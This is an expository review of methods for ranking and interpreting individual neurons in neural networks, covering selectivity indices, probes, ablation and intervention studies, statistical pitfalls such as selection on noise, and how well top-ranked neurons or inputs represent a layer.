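Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted the class selectivity index from neuroscience in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. The index is 0 for a neuron with the same average activation on every class and 1 for a neuron that is active on only one class. A neuron that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5, and so does one that averages 0.06 and 0.02, although its activations are a hundred times smaller.

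The *difference of class means* keeps the scale, and gives these two neurons scores of 4 and 0.04. A common variant, the Fisher score, divides the difference by the typical spread of activations within a class. *Information gain* works with uncertainty instead of averages. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) sorts a neuron's activations into eight bins and calculates how much knowing the bin $b$ reduces the uncertainty $H$ about the label $Y$:

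$$IG=H(Y)-\sum_b P(b)\,H(Y\mid b)$$

With two equally common labels, the information gain is 1 bit if the bin always determines the label and 0 if it gives no information about the label. The same study also ranks its neurons (single numbers in an attention head's output) by ablation, and notes that the two rankings can disagree because information gain doesn't use the model's predictions.

*Probe weights* score each neuron by the size of its weight in a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the label from the activations. The score also depends on the other neurons. If two neurons carry the same signal, a probe with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights may put all the weight on one of them, while a penalty on squared weights splits it evenly. A neuron can therefore drop from the top of the ranking to the bottom just because another neuron duplicates its signal.

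### Encoded and used information

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 6 on plural subjects and 2 on singular ones, with little variation. Scores based on what a neuron encodes will tend to rate it highly. But if no later component responds to the direction of its output vector, ablating the neuron won't change the model's output. Conversely, a neuron with an activation of 5 on every input carries no information about the label, but replacing that activation with zero may greatly damage the model's performance if later layers depend on it.

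Ranking neurons by the difference of class means is like attribution patching without the gradient. A neuron with a difference of 4 and a gradient of 0 contributes nothing, but it ranks above a neuron with a difference of 0.5 and a gradient of 3, which contributes 1.5.

Probes can also find information easily in a model's activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that the input to a deterministic model fixes all its activations, so a probe cannot find anything in them that the input didn't already contain. It is therefore unsurprising that a probe can read tense from a layer that has processed a verb. This result leaves open how the model organises the information and whether the model uses it. *Before the Choice* also cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues, which found that probes can be highly accurate on properties that a model does not need for its task.

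### Class selectivity in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter in three image classifiers: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a whole feature map, the outputs of one filter across the image. They set one unit at a time to zero, measured how much the network's performance on test images fell, and compared that drop with the unit's selectivity.

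Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity did not reliably indicate how much damage ablating it would do. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the others. The selectivity index misses units that carry a little information about many classes, but the results were similar with mutual information, which counts such units.

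Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, replied by ablating many neurons together, because large networks often have more neurons than they need and removing any single one may have almost no effect. They ranked the neurons of small fully connected networks and zeroed more and more of them, starting from the bottom or the top of the ranking, or in random order for comparison. They averaged each result over 35 or 50 separately trained networks.

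Ranking all the neurons in a network together confirmed the earlier finding that removing the neurons with the least information about the class did more damage than removing neurons at random. The difference was especially large in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Ranking each layer separately reversed the result for networks with ReLU neurons. Removing high-scoring neurons did more damage than removing random ones, and removing low-scoring neurons generally did less.

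The reason is that scores rise with depth. Neurons in the first layer detect general features that say little about the class on their own, but the second layer can't work without them. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship holds within every group but reverses when one pools the groups. Four made-up neurons are enough to produce it:

| Neuron | Layer | Selectivity | Damage when ablated |
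|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| b | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| c | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| d | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |

In each layer, the more selective neuron matters more, but the Spearman correlation between selectivity and importance across all four neurons is −0.6. Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing such scores across layers.

Simpson's paradox can't fully explain the earlier results, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each layer of their convolutional networks. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. The remaining disagreement is more likely due to differences between the networks. The convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and Amjad and colleagues got less clear results for networks trained with it and for networks with sigmoid neurons.

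Even within a layer, a score for single neurons can miss information that several neurons carry jointly. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on-off neurons where the class is 1 if exactly one is on and 0 otherwise. Each neuron alone may carry no information about the class, even though the pair determines it.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place. Ablation can't answer this, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. They instead added the average selectivity of all units to the training objective:

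$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\cdot\text{mean selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. In ResNet18, a convolutional network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, the best negative setting cut mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was no worse than without the penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every setting tested, down to about 25% at the strongest. In a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced selectivity about twentyfold, while accuracy fell by roughly 2 percentage points.

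The networks could have kept the same selectivity by spreading it over combinations of units, which the penalty did not measure. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity, and found that the penalty had reduced that maximum too. The result is only weak evidence about rankings, however, because training with the penalty produces a different network, and an ordinary network may still rely on its selective units.

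### Separating the ranking from the probe

Researchers studying language models usually checked a ranking by training a probe on the top *k* neurons alone and reporting the probe's accuracy. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) objected that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking, and that it measures only what the neurons encode.

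They worked mainly with a multilingual version of BERT, an early language model that represents each word by 768 numbers per layer. Those numbers are the "neurons" in this study, so they are entries in a layer's output and not hidden units of an MLP block. The properties were 13 grammatical attributes, such as number, gender and tense, in nine languages. With three layers tested, this gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. For each one, they produced three rankings:

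- *Linear* trains a linear probe and ranks neurons by the average absolute size of their weights.
- *Gaussian* fits a normal distribution to the activations for each label. It picks the neuron that predicts the label best, then the neuron that adds most to the first, and so on.
- *Probeless*, their own method, trains nothing. It adds up the absolute differences between a neuron's mean activations $q_i$ for every pair of labels $z$ and $z'$:

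$$r_i=\sum_{z,z'}\big|q_i(z)-q_i(z')\big|$$

They used each ranking from top to bottom and from bottom to top, and added a random order, for seven orders in all. They tested every order with both a linear and a Gaussian probe, so that at least one of the probes had not been used to produce the ranking.

In almost half of the 156 combinations, every top-to-bottom ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed neurons than the linear probe did with its own top neurons. In other cases, the linear probe beat the Gaussian one in the same way. A researcher who compared only the two complete methods, each with its own probe, would have attributed the probe's advantage to the ranking.

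Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorisation. Antverg and Belinkov measured this with a control task from Hewitt and Liang (2019), which gives every word a random label, so a probe can only do well by memorising words. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task was smaller for the Gaussian probe than for the linear one in all 156 combinations.

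Holding the probe fixed gives a fairer comparison of the rankings. All three placed informative neurons above uninformative ones. The Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons, and even the linear probe did better with it than with the linear ranking. The linear ranking was better for large sets, and Probeless usually came third.

### Testing whether the model uses the neurons

Antverg and Belinkov then stopped using probes and intervened on the model, using English, Spanish and French. They could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without changing the model's predictions, perhaps because other neurons carried the same information. When the model did make errors, it mostly predicted punctuation or common words such as "and". Zero ablation hardly distinguished the rankings, and in some cases a reversed ranking did better than the original.

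A second intervention, which they call translation, pushes the selected neurons from their typical values for one label towards those for another:

$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+\alpha_i\,\big(q_i(z')-q_i(z)\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's value, and the coefficient $\alpha_i$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. The intervention succeeds if the model predicts the same word with a different value of the attribute. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts as a success, but changing it to "prepared" doesn't. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 Probeless neurons succeeded for 37% of predictions, while ablating them succeeded for none.

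The table gives success rates for layer 12 at the point where moving more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons moved in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The interventions nearly reversed the order of the methods from the probing tests. Probeless, usually third in the probing tests, did best in most of the interventions, and Gaussian did worst. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Linear and Probeless did best, and Gaussian again did worst. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same. Translating the neurons at the bottom of any of the three rankings had no effect on the output, which is evidence of this overlap.

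Probeless's win is less convincing because the test favors it. Translation moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, and for an attribute with two values, that difference is exactly the Probeless score. For any number of neurons, Probeless therefore selects the ones that translation will move furthest. A fairer test would move every selected set by the same total distance. The gap between Linear and Gaussian is harder to explain this way, although Linear may share some of the advantage because its top neurons overlapped more with Probeless's than Gaussian's did.

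### Agreement between methods

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, looked for a way to judge rankings without a probe. They first showed that a probe can be nearly as accurate with random neurons as with top-ranked ones. On parts of speech in BERT, 100 random neurons gave an accuracy of 92%, against 95% to 98% for the top 100 from four ranking methods. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which predicts factual errors from MLP neurons, faces the same problem in newer models. It compares its selected neurons with 250 random sets from the same layers. On one set of trivia questions, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size from 4 to 256. Elsewhere, they did so only up to 64 neurons in a Mistral model and 128 in a Llama model, which suggests that many neurons carry some of the information.

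Fan and colleagues instead assumed that a neuron is more likely to be important if several methods select it. They scored six methods by how much each one's top 10, 30 and 50 neurons overlapped with those of the others. The six were a Gaussian probe, three linear probes with different penalties, Probeless, and a method based on how often high activation coincides with the concept.

Probeless had the highest score. Among the best methods, Probeless and one linear probe shared up to 66% of their top neurons, and that probe and another shared up to 64%. Overlap across all the methods was much lower. The average index of overlap, which is 1 for identical sets, was 0.27 for Probeless, 0.09 for the Gaussian probe and 0.02 for a random selection.

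Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby" in the vote. Three of the six voting methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalty. A method that finds a different but equally important set of neurons would get a low score.

More varied methods would reduce this problem, but their agreement still would not be causal evidence. All six methods use the same activations and labels, and none intervenes on the model. If a neuron follows the concept perfectly but no later component responds to it, all six may still rank it highly, because it does encode the concept.

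Stability across data samples has the same limitation. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) ranked parts of five language models by several methods and removed the parts that each method rated least important. The ranking by mean activation hardly changed with the amount of data used to compute it, but removing the parts it rated least important ruined the models' ability to predict text. Removing those rated least important by attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, did far less damage.

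### Regulatory heads in a model of gene expression

Geneformer is a transformer trained on the activity of genes in single cells. Biologists would like to use its attention weights to infer which genes regulate which. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well their attention weights matched a database of known regulatory pairs. He then zeroed the top heads and measured how well the model's attention still predicted the results of 280 experiments in which biologists had suppressed a single gene and recorded which others changed.

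The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed gene scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

| Heads ablated | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 "regulatory" heads | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Only the random ablation in this table had a statistically significant effect. Kendiukhov concludes that the heads ranked as regulatory are causally less important than random ones. The evidence for this is weak, because ablating the random heads reduced performance by only 0.007, and two of three smaller random sets had no significant effect.

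The measure may also miss much of what the top heads do. The baseline AUROC of 0.704 equals the score for attention in layer 13 of 18. If the ablation experiments also took their predictions from layer 13, no head in a later layer could have affected them. Consistent with this, ablating every head in layer 14, or the MLP blocks of layers 13 to 15, left the AUROC at exactly 0.704, whereas ablating the MLP block in layer 8 lowered it. The regulatory ranking favours late layers, while random heads come from any layer. Ablating the top-ranked heads changed the model's logits 23 times as much as ablating the same number of random heads, the reverse of the order found with AUROC.

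A simpler comparison is stronger evidence against the regulatory interpretation. The variance of a gene's activity, which can be calculated without a model, predicted the experimental results with an AUROC of 0.881. Adding attention scores to simple statistics like this one did not improve the predictions. Attention can therefore match a regulatory database fairly well without improving predictions of the effects of suppressing a gene.

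### Discriminative neurons and the model's own readout

In the small elliptic-curve transformer, one can calculate exactly how the final MLP neurons contribute to the answer. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, a probe trained on the 20 of 512 neurons with the highest Fisher scores separated the two classes of curve with an AUROC of 0.992. When neurons were ranked by output weight instead, summing the top 20 activations, each multiplied by the model's own weight, gave an AUROC of 0.956. The same sum gave 0.501 to 0.507, about chance, with the top one to five neurons, and 0.883 with the top six. The two methods reached the same AUROC at about 200 neurons.

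The two sets of 20 neurons come from different rankings, so the gap reflects different neurons as well as different weights, although the paper's abstract describes 0.956 as what the model extracts from "the same neurons". The abstract also calls the readout suboptimal, but the full model's AUROC is at least 0.999, so there is little wrong with the readout as a whole. Training adjusted the model's weights to work with all 512 neurons together, while a probe can fit new weights to any 20.

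Together, the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores add 9.71 on average to the logit difference for curves of one class and 1.19 for the other, so the model uses them to tell the classes apart. Three of the top five weight their inputs almost exactly as a known formula from number theory does. However, what a neuron encodes does not reliably show which class it pushes the output towards. Six of the 20 push it towards the class on which they are less active.

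The ranking by output weight fails for the opposite reason. A neuron with a large weight does nothing to separate the classes if its activation is the same for both. Multiplying a neuron's output weight by the difference between its mean activations on the two classes gives its average direct contribution to the separation, which neither ranking measures.

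## From the highest- and lowest-scoring neurons to the whole layer

Even if a score measured every neuron's contribution exactly, the ten highest-scoring neurons would not be a representative sample of their layer. They were chosen for their high scores, so any property that goes with a high score will be more common among them than among the rest.

Even a small random sample supports a conclusion about the whole layer. Suppose 60 neurons are drawn at random from a layer of 1,000 and none responds to punctuation. If 5% of the layer did respond, a sample of 60 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time, so the true figure is probably lower. The top 60 neurons in a ranking set no such limit, because the other 940 could all respond to punctuation. How well the top neurons represent the layer depends on how much of its effect they account for and how accurately the researcher has measured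 that share.

### The share of the total effect

The *share of effect* of the top $k$ neurons is the sum of their absolute scores divided by the sum for the whole layer:

$$\text{share}(k)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|s_{(i)}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}|s_{(i)}|}$$

Here $s_{(1)}$ is the largest score in absolute value, $s_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on. A layer of 1,000 neurons might have ten with an effect of 0.2 each and 990 with an effect of 0.005 each. In a plot of the scores, the ten would stand far above the rest, because each is 40 times as strong. But their effects add up to 2.0, while the other 990 add up to 4.95, so the top ten account for only 29% of the total. The top 305 neurons are needed to reach half the total, and the top 722 to reach 80%.

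Signed scores can give a very different figure for the same layer. If 495 of the weak neurons push the output towards "Mary" and 495 push it towards "John", their effects cancel and the top ten supply the entire logit difference. The top ten's net share is then 100%, while their absolute share is still 29%. The net share is useful for explaining where the model's preference comes from, but not for describing what the neurons in the layer do, because it leaves out the effects of the other 990.

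Measurement error also distorts the absolute share. Errors don't cancel in a sum of absolute values, so a neuron with no effect still adds to the total. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.00625, inert neurons will have an average absolute score of 0.005. The 990 weak neurons in the example could therefore all be inert, in which case the top ten hold 100% of the effect, not 29%. One way to check is to measure every neuron twice on separate data and multiply its two scores. Independent errors average out across these products, so the mean product estimates the mean squared effect and is near zero for a group of inert neurons.

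### Selection on noise

A neuron can also reach the top of a ranking through error alone. If none of 1,000 neurons has any effect and their scores are pure noise, the largest score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero on average, and the ten largest will average about 2.6. With the 250,880 neurons of the small reasoning model that Mishra studied, the largest would average about 4.6 standard deviations above zero, which would look like very strong evidence of an effect if that neuron were considered alone.

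When real effects are present, the scores at the top are still too large on average, because a neuron is more likely to get there if its error happens to be positive. Statisticians correct for this by *shrinkage*. Suppose the true effects $t_i$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and both follow normal distributions. The best estimate of a neuron's true effect, given its score $s_i$, is then

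$$\mathbb{E}[t_i\mid s_i]=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s_i-\mu)$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between neurons. One can estimate it by scoring all the neurons on two separate datasets of the same size and correlating the results. With a mean effect of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.5, a neuron that scored 0.21 probably has a true effect of about 0.11. With a correlation of zero, the best estimate for every neuron is the mean, and the ranking contains no information.

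When a few neurons in a layer have very large effects and most have almost none, the formula pulls the strong ones too far towards the mean. Re-measuring on held-out data avoids this problem because it needs no assumption about how the effects are distributed. Researchers rank the neurons on one part of the data, then measure the effects of the top *k* on another part and report those. The errors in the new measurements are independent of the selection, so in the pure-noise example the average of the top ten would fall from 2.6 standard deviations to about zero.

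Arora and colleagues followed this practice in their work on subject-verb agreement. They selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the selected set on 40 other pairs. Both groups of sentences came from the same templates, so the test guards against lucky selection but does not show that the neurons matter in other kinds of sentence. Re-measuring the selected neurons also cannot recover a neuron that measurement error kept out of the top *k*.

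### What the bottom of a ranking means

Five made-up neurons show how misleading it is to confuse the bottom of a signed ranking, which holds opponents of the answer, with the bottom of an absolute one:

| Neuron | Effect on logit difference | Place by signed score | Place by absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| b | +0.4 | 2 | 3 |
| c | +0.02 | 3 | 5 |
| d | −0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| e | −0.9 | 5 | 2 |

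The lowest neuron in the signed ranking is e, which has the second-largest effect of the five, so deleting it as unimportant would raise the logit difference by 0.9. The lowest neuron in the absolute ranking is c, and anyone who studies it expecting a neuron that lowers the logit difference will find that it does almost nothing. Comparing the top and bottom of a signed ranking also leaves out the inert neurons, because they sit in the middle.

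A neuron with a small measured effect can have a larger true effect. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the scores closest to zero will be very small, partly because errors of the opposite sign cancel some real effects. The neurons at the bottom of a ranking by absolute score therefore tend to have larger effects than those measured. Saturation and self-repair can also put important neurons there.

Dixit and colleagues ranked components by Shapley values, which can be negative, so the lowest-ranked components may harm performance rather than have no effect. They ranked the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B by their contribution to simple arithmetic, then removed some and tested the model on grade-school word problems, of which it normally solves about 65%. Removing the lowest-ranked expert raised accuracy slightly. They suggest that the model sometimes routes text to this expert when another would do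 better, although such a small gain could also be chance. Removing the lowest five lowered accuracy by 4% on average, and removing the lowest 70 lowered it by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked expert. Part of that loss may come from the change of task, since an expert that contributes nothing to adding large numbers may still help the model read a word problem.

The sign of a neuron's effect can also vary within a task. In networks that Dixit and colleagues trained on handwritten digits without penalizing large weights, some neurons helped with certain digits and hurt with others. The same neuron can therefore rank near the top for one digit and near the bottom for another.

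Training strongly affects whether the lowest-ranked neurons are dispensable. In a network with 200 hidden neurons trained with a penalty on the weights, removing the 160 lowest-ranked neurons did not reduce accuracy, but removing the top 40 reduced it to chance. Without the penalty, removing the lowest 160 lowered accuracy slightly, and removing the top 40 left it at 50%. Dixit and colleagues summarise such differences with an entropy-based index from 0 to 1, which is higher when contributions are more evenly spread. The index was higher without the penalty at every network size they tried, and higher for the digit 9 than for the digit 1, which is little more than a straight line.

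### Behaviours that depend on few neurons

For some behaviours in language models, a few neurons carry most of the effect. An early example is GPT-2 small's handling of years. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model gives far more probability to endings above 32 than to lower ones. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced most of this behaviour to a few attention heads and four late MLP blocks, then examined the 3,072 neurons of one block, MLP 10. For most of these neurons, replacing the neuron's direct contribution with its value on a sentence whose start year ended in 01 changed almost nothing.

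No single neuron that mattered could compute "greater than" on its own. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, so it always changes the logits of the different years in the same proportions. But the block has to favour 33 to 99 after 1732 and only 71 to 99 after 1770. The fourth most important neuron favours later years whatever the start year, and a researcher who took it as typical would conclude that the whole block does the same. Summing the top ten neurons gives a rough version of "greater than", and summing the top 100 or 200 gives a much sharper one. A few per cent of the block's neurons are therefore enough to show what it does, but only if one adds their outputs together instead of describing each neuron separately.

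Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, used attribution patching to rank GPT-J's neurons as the model added two numbers below 100. When they kept the top 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and set the rest to their average values, the model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. About 700 of these neurons accounted for 80% of the direct effect of all 4,587.

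Someone who studied only those 700 neurons would miss the addition itself. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J represents a number by several repeating signals, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, like the hands of a clock. MLP blocks 14 to 18 combine the signals of the two inputs into those of their sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn the sum into logits. Of the neurons with the largest direct effects, 84% come after layer 18, so most of the top-ranked neurons read out a sum computed earlier.

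Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled each neuron's input (the value before the nonlinear function) with a formula built from the four periods, and the fit was typically closer for neurons with larger total effects. Replacing the selected neurons' real values with the formula's values preserved roughly three quarters of their performance. This is good support for the theory, but a few plots of the strongest neurons would have overstated how well it fits even the selected 1%.

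They had to choose their measure of success carefully, because ablating some neurons raised the average logit difference while lowering accuracy. They guess that these ablations help a lot on some prompts and not at all on others. If so, a neuron might be at the bottom of a signed ranking because of its effect on a minority of prompts.

Arora and colleagues used RelP to find a far smaller set, of about 200 neurons, for subject-verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons at each token position. The study counts a neuron separately at every position, so the 200 include some neurons more than once. Agreement probably needs fewer neurons than addition, because the model only has to tell singular from plural, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark's task has 10,000 different problems. The two studies also measure success differently, by logit difference for agreement and by accuracy for addition.

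How concentrated an effect looks also depends on which units are ranked. When Arora and colleagues ranked the entries of the MLP blocks' output vectors instead of the neurons inside the blocks, they needed sets about 100 times as large. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which favors keeping distinct functions in distinct neurons. No comparable operation acts on the entries of the output vector.

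### How much ordinary text small groups account for

These behaviours are also a selected sample, because researchers chose them for being narrow and having clear right answers. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did not choose behaviours in advance. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million passages, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each passage, they scored neurons at the last position by activation times gradient and kept the top five in every layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, and used a clustering algorithm to find groups of up to 128 neurons across all layers.

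They tested the groups on a further ten million passages. The measure was the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after an intervention, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. For a group to explain a set of layers on a given prompt, it had to pass three tests:

- Zeroing the group's neurons in those layers changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
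- Zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers does so too, which shows that the layers matter for this prompt.
- Zeroing all of them except the group leaves the prediction almost intact (a divergence of at most 0.2).

In the last two tests, Shilov and colleagues also left alone a few "always on" neurons, which rank in the top five of their layer on more than a fifth of all prompts.

| Largest group allowed | Layers explained by a single group | Share of held-out prompts |
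|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | at least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | at least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | at least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | at least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | at least 8 | 2.5% |

One of the best groups, with six neurons in six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Nearly all the prompts on which the group passed the tests end in "an". To test whether the group matters whenever the word occurs, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. When they kept these six neurons and four always-on neurons and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

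This is much stronger evidence than a list of high scores, but groups like this one cover only a small part of ordinary text. For about nine prompts in ten, no group that Shilov and colleagues found accounts for even one layer. When a group passes, the explanation is still partial, because all the other layers run normally during the test. Some of the coverage would also occur with the wrong groups. In a smaller run, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, and the shuffled groups still covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups.

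The share of the model's behaviour that depends on few neurons could be higher than 10.3%. The scores may miss important neurons, the data may contain too few examples of rare behaviours, and the clustering puts each neuron in only one group at a time (although Shilov and colleagues pooled six runs at different levels of detail). The method also ignores everything before the last position. The choice of score makes a large difference. In the smaller run, groups built from activation size alone covered less than 3% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled groups.

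The figures may make the scores look more concentrated than they are across the whole network. Shilov and colleagues left out the last two of the 32 layers because the scores there seemed to be spread over more neurons, even on single prompts. Direct effects on the answer are often largest near the end of a model, so generalising from a few neurons is especially risky there.

A language model sorted the groups by function. Groups for common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 31% of the covered prompts, groups that lower the probability of a particular word for 20%, formatting for 19%, and grammar for 15%. Retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, accounted for only 3%. The labels are rough, but they suggest that neuron groups are easiest to find for frequent, fairly mechanical choices. Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model gains most from dedicating neurons to computations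 that recur often and need an exact answer, but they note that their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily. Under either explanation, success with agreement or closing brackets is a poor guide to how many neurons the model uses to continue an argument or choose the tone of a reply.

### Single neurons and groups of a hundred

Mishra tested whether one can measure the importance of single neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. He ablated neuron groups of different sizes and recorded the change in *loss*, the average negative log probability of the right token, over the model's written reasoning. To find the smallest effect he could detect, he also made changes to the model no larger than rounding errors, and these moved the loss by about 0.0001. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of that limit.

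Scores that small are not reproducible. The table compares the rank correlations that Mishra found between two halves of the data with those expected if the neurons in a group had independent effects that added up, and if every measurement had an error of the same size. Under those assumptions, a correlation of $r$ for single neurons becomes $Gr/(1+(G-1)r)$ for groups of $G$.

| Neurons per group | Correlation between halves | Expected from the single-neuron figure |
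|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | – |
| 3 | −0.366 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.367 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.86 |

The formula is for ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations, so this is only a rough guide. Still, it shows why groups work better. A larger group has a larger effect, while the error of a single measurement stays about the same. The negative value for groups of three is almost certainly due to chance, which suggests that the other figures for small groups are uncertain too. Mishra concludes that importance becomes measurable at around 100 neurons, roughly where the effects also rise above the measurement floor.

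He also took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of ablating each whole group with the sum of the effects of ablating its neurons one at a time. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, which would imply that ablation lowers the loss. Ablating the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them, and the group effect was typically only about a tenth the size of the sum.

Mishra explains this by cancellation between neurons, but cancellation alone isn't enough. If effects added, positive and negative effects would cancel in the group just as they do in the sum, and the group's measured effect would match the sum of the single-neuron effects. The neurons may interact, or the single-neuron measurements may share a slight bias. Random errors would make only about half the sums negative, but an offset of −0.00001 per neuron, a tenth of the measurement floor, would add up to −0.001 for every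 group, which is the scale on which Mishra plots these sums. The experiment is convincing evidence that one can't add up single-neuron scores in this model, but weaker evidence about how the neurons affect each other.

It also doesn't show that the top of a neuron ranking is worthless. As with the attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B, a low rank correlation may come almost entirely from the many components with tiny effects. Mishra's results are consistent with this. Ablating the top 1% of neurons raised the loss by 0.70, while ablating random groups, even ones ten times as large, raised it by at most 0.085. Ablating the top 10% raised it by 1.68, only 2.4 times as much as the top 1%. He ranked these neurons by attribution patching, which had failed his own accuracy check for single neurons, with a rank correlation of 0.65 with true ablation. The ranking still identified a group of neurons that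 matters much more than random groups.

Shilov and colleagues' small groups are compatible with Mishra's limit of 100 because the two studies measure different things. Mishra averages over all the tokens in long passages of reasoning. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.5 on one token in 10,000 and has no effect elsewhere, its average effect is 0.00005, half the measurement floor. The same neuron could be very important on some prompts. Other neurons score low because they are redundant. For example, removing any one of the six "an" neurons does almost no damage. A score near zero in a broad average can therefore mean that a neuron does nothing, that it rarely does anything, or that other neurons compensate when it is removed.

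### The inputs that activate a neuron most

Researchers usually work out what a neuron does by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This repeats the same sampling error, with inputs in place of neurons. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this error in ResNet-50, an older image classifier. They set each neuron (here a whole channel) to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 test images. They then calculated what share of each neuron's total impact came from the images that activated it most.

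| Most active images | Number of images | Share of the neuron's impact |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% | 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 1,000 | 10% |
| Top 10% | 5,000 | 31% |
| Top 50% | 25,000 | 77% |

An image in the top 100 has about eight times the average impact, but there are so few of them that 98.5% of the neuron's impact comes from other images. The top 100's share was larger in later layers, but still only 2% in the last group of layers. Popular methods for describing neurons used the top 15 or the top 100 images.

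This does little harm when a neuron responds to weaker versions of the same thing lower down the list. One late neuron in ResNet-50, for example, responds to birds at all levels of activation, though the kind of bird varies with the level. Another is most active on snow and skiing but responds at lower levels to dog-like animals, which would be hard to guess from its top images.

Language models have the same problem, and the usual way of scoring explanations can hide it. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten text excerpts, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8,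 the top 0.6%. They wrote new sentences containing phrases that matched each description, and collected other sentences on which the neuron was active. The neurons were active on only 64% of the phrases that matched their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the phrases on which the neurons were active. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

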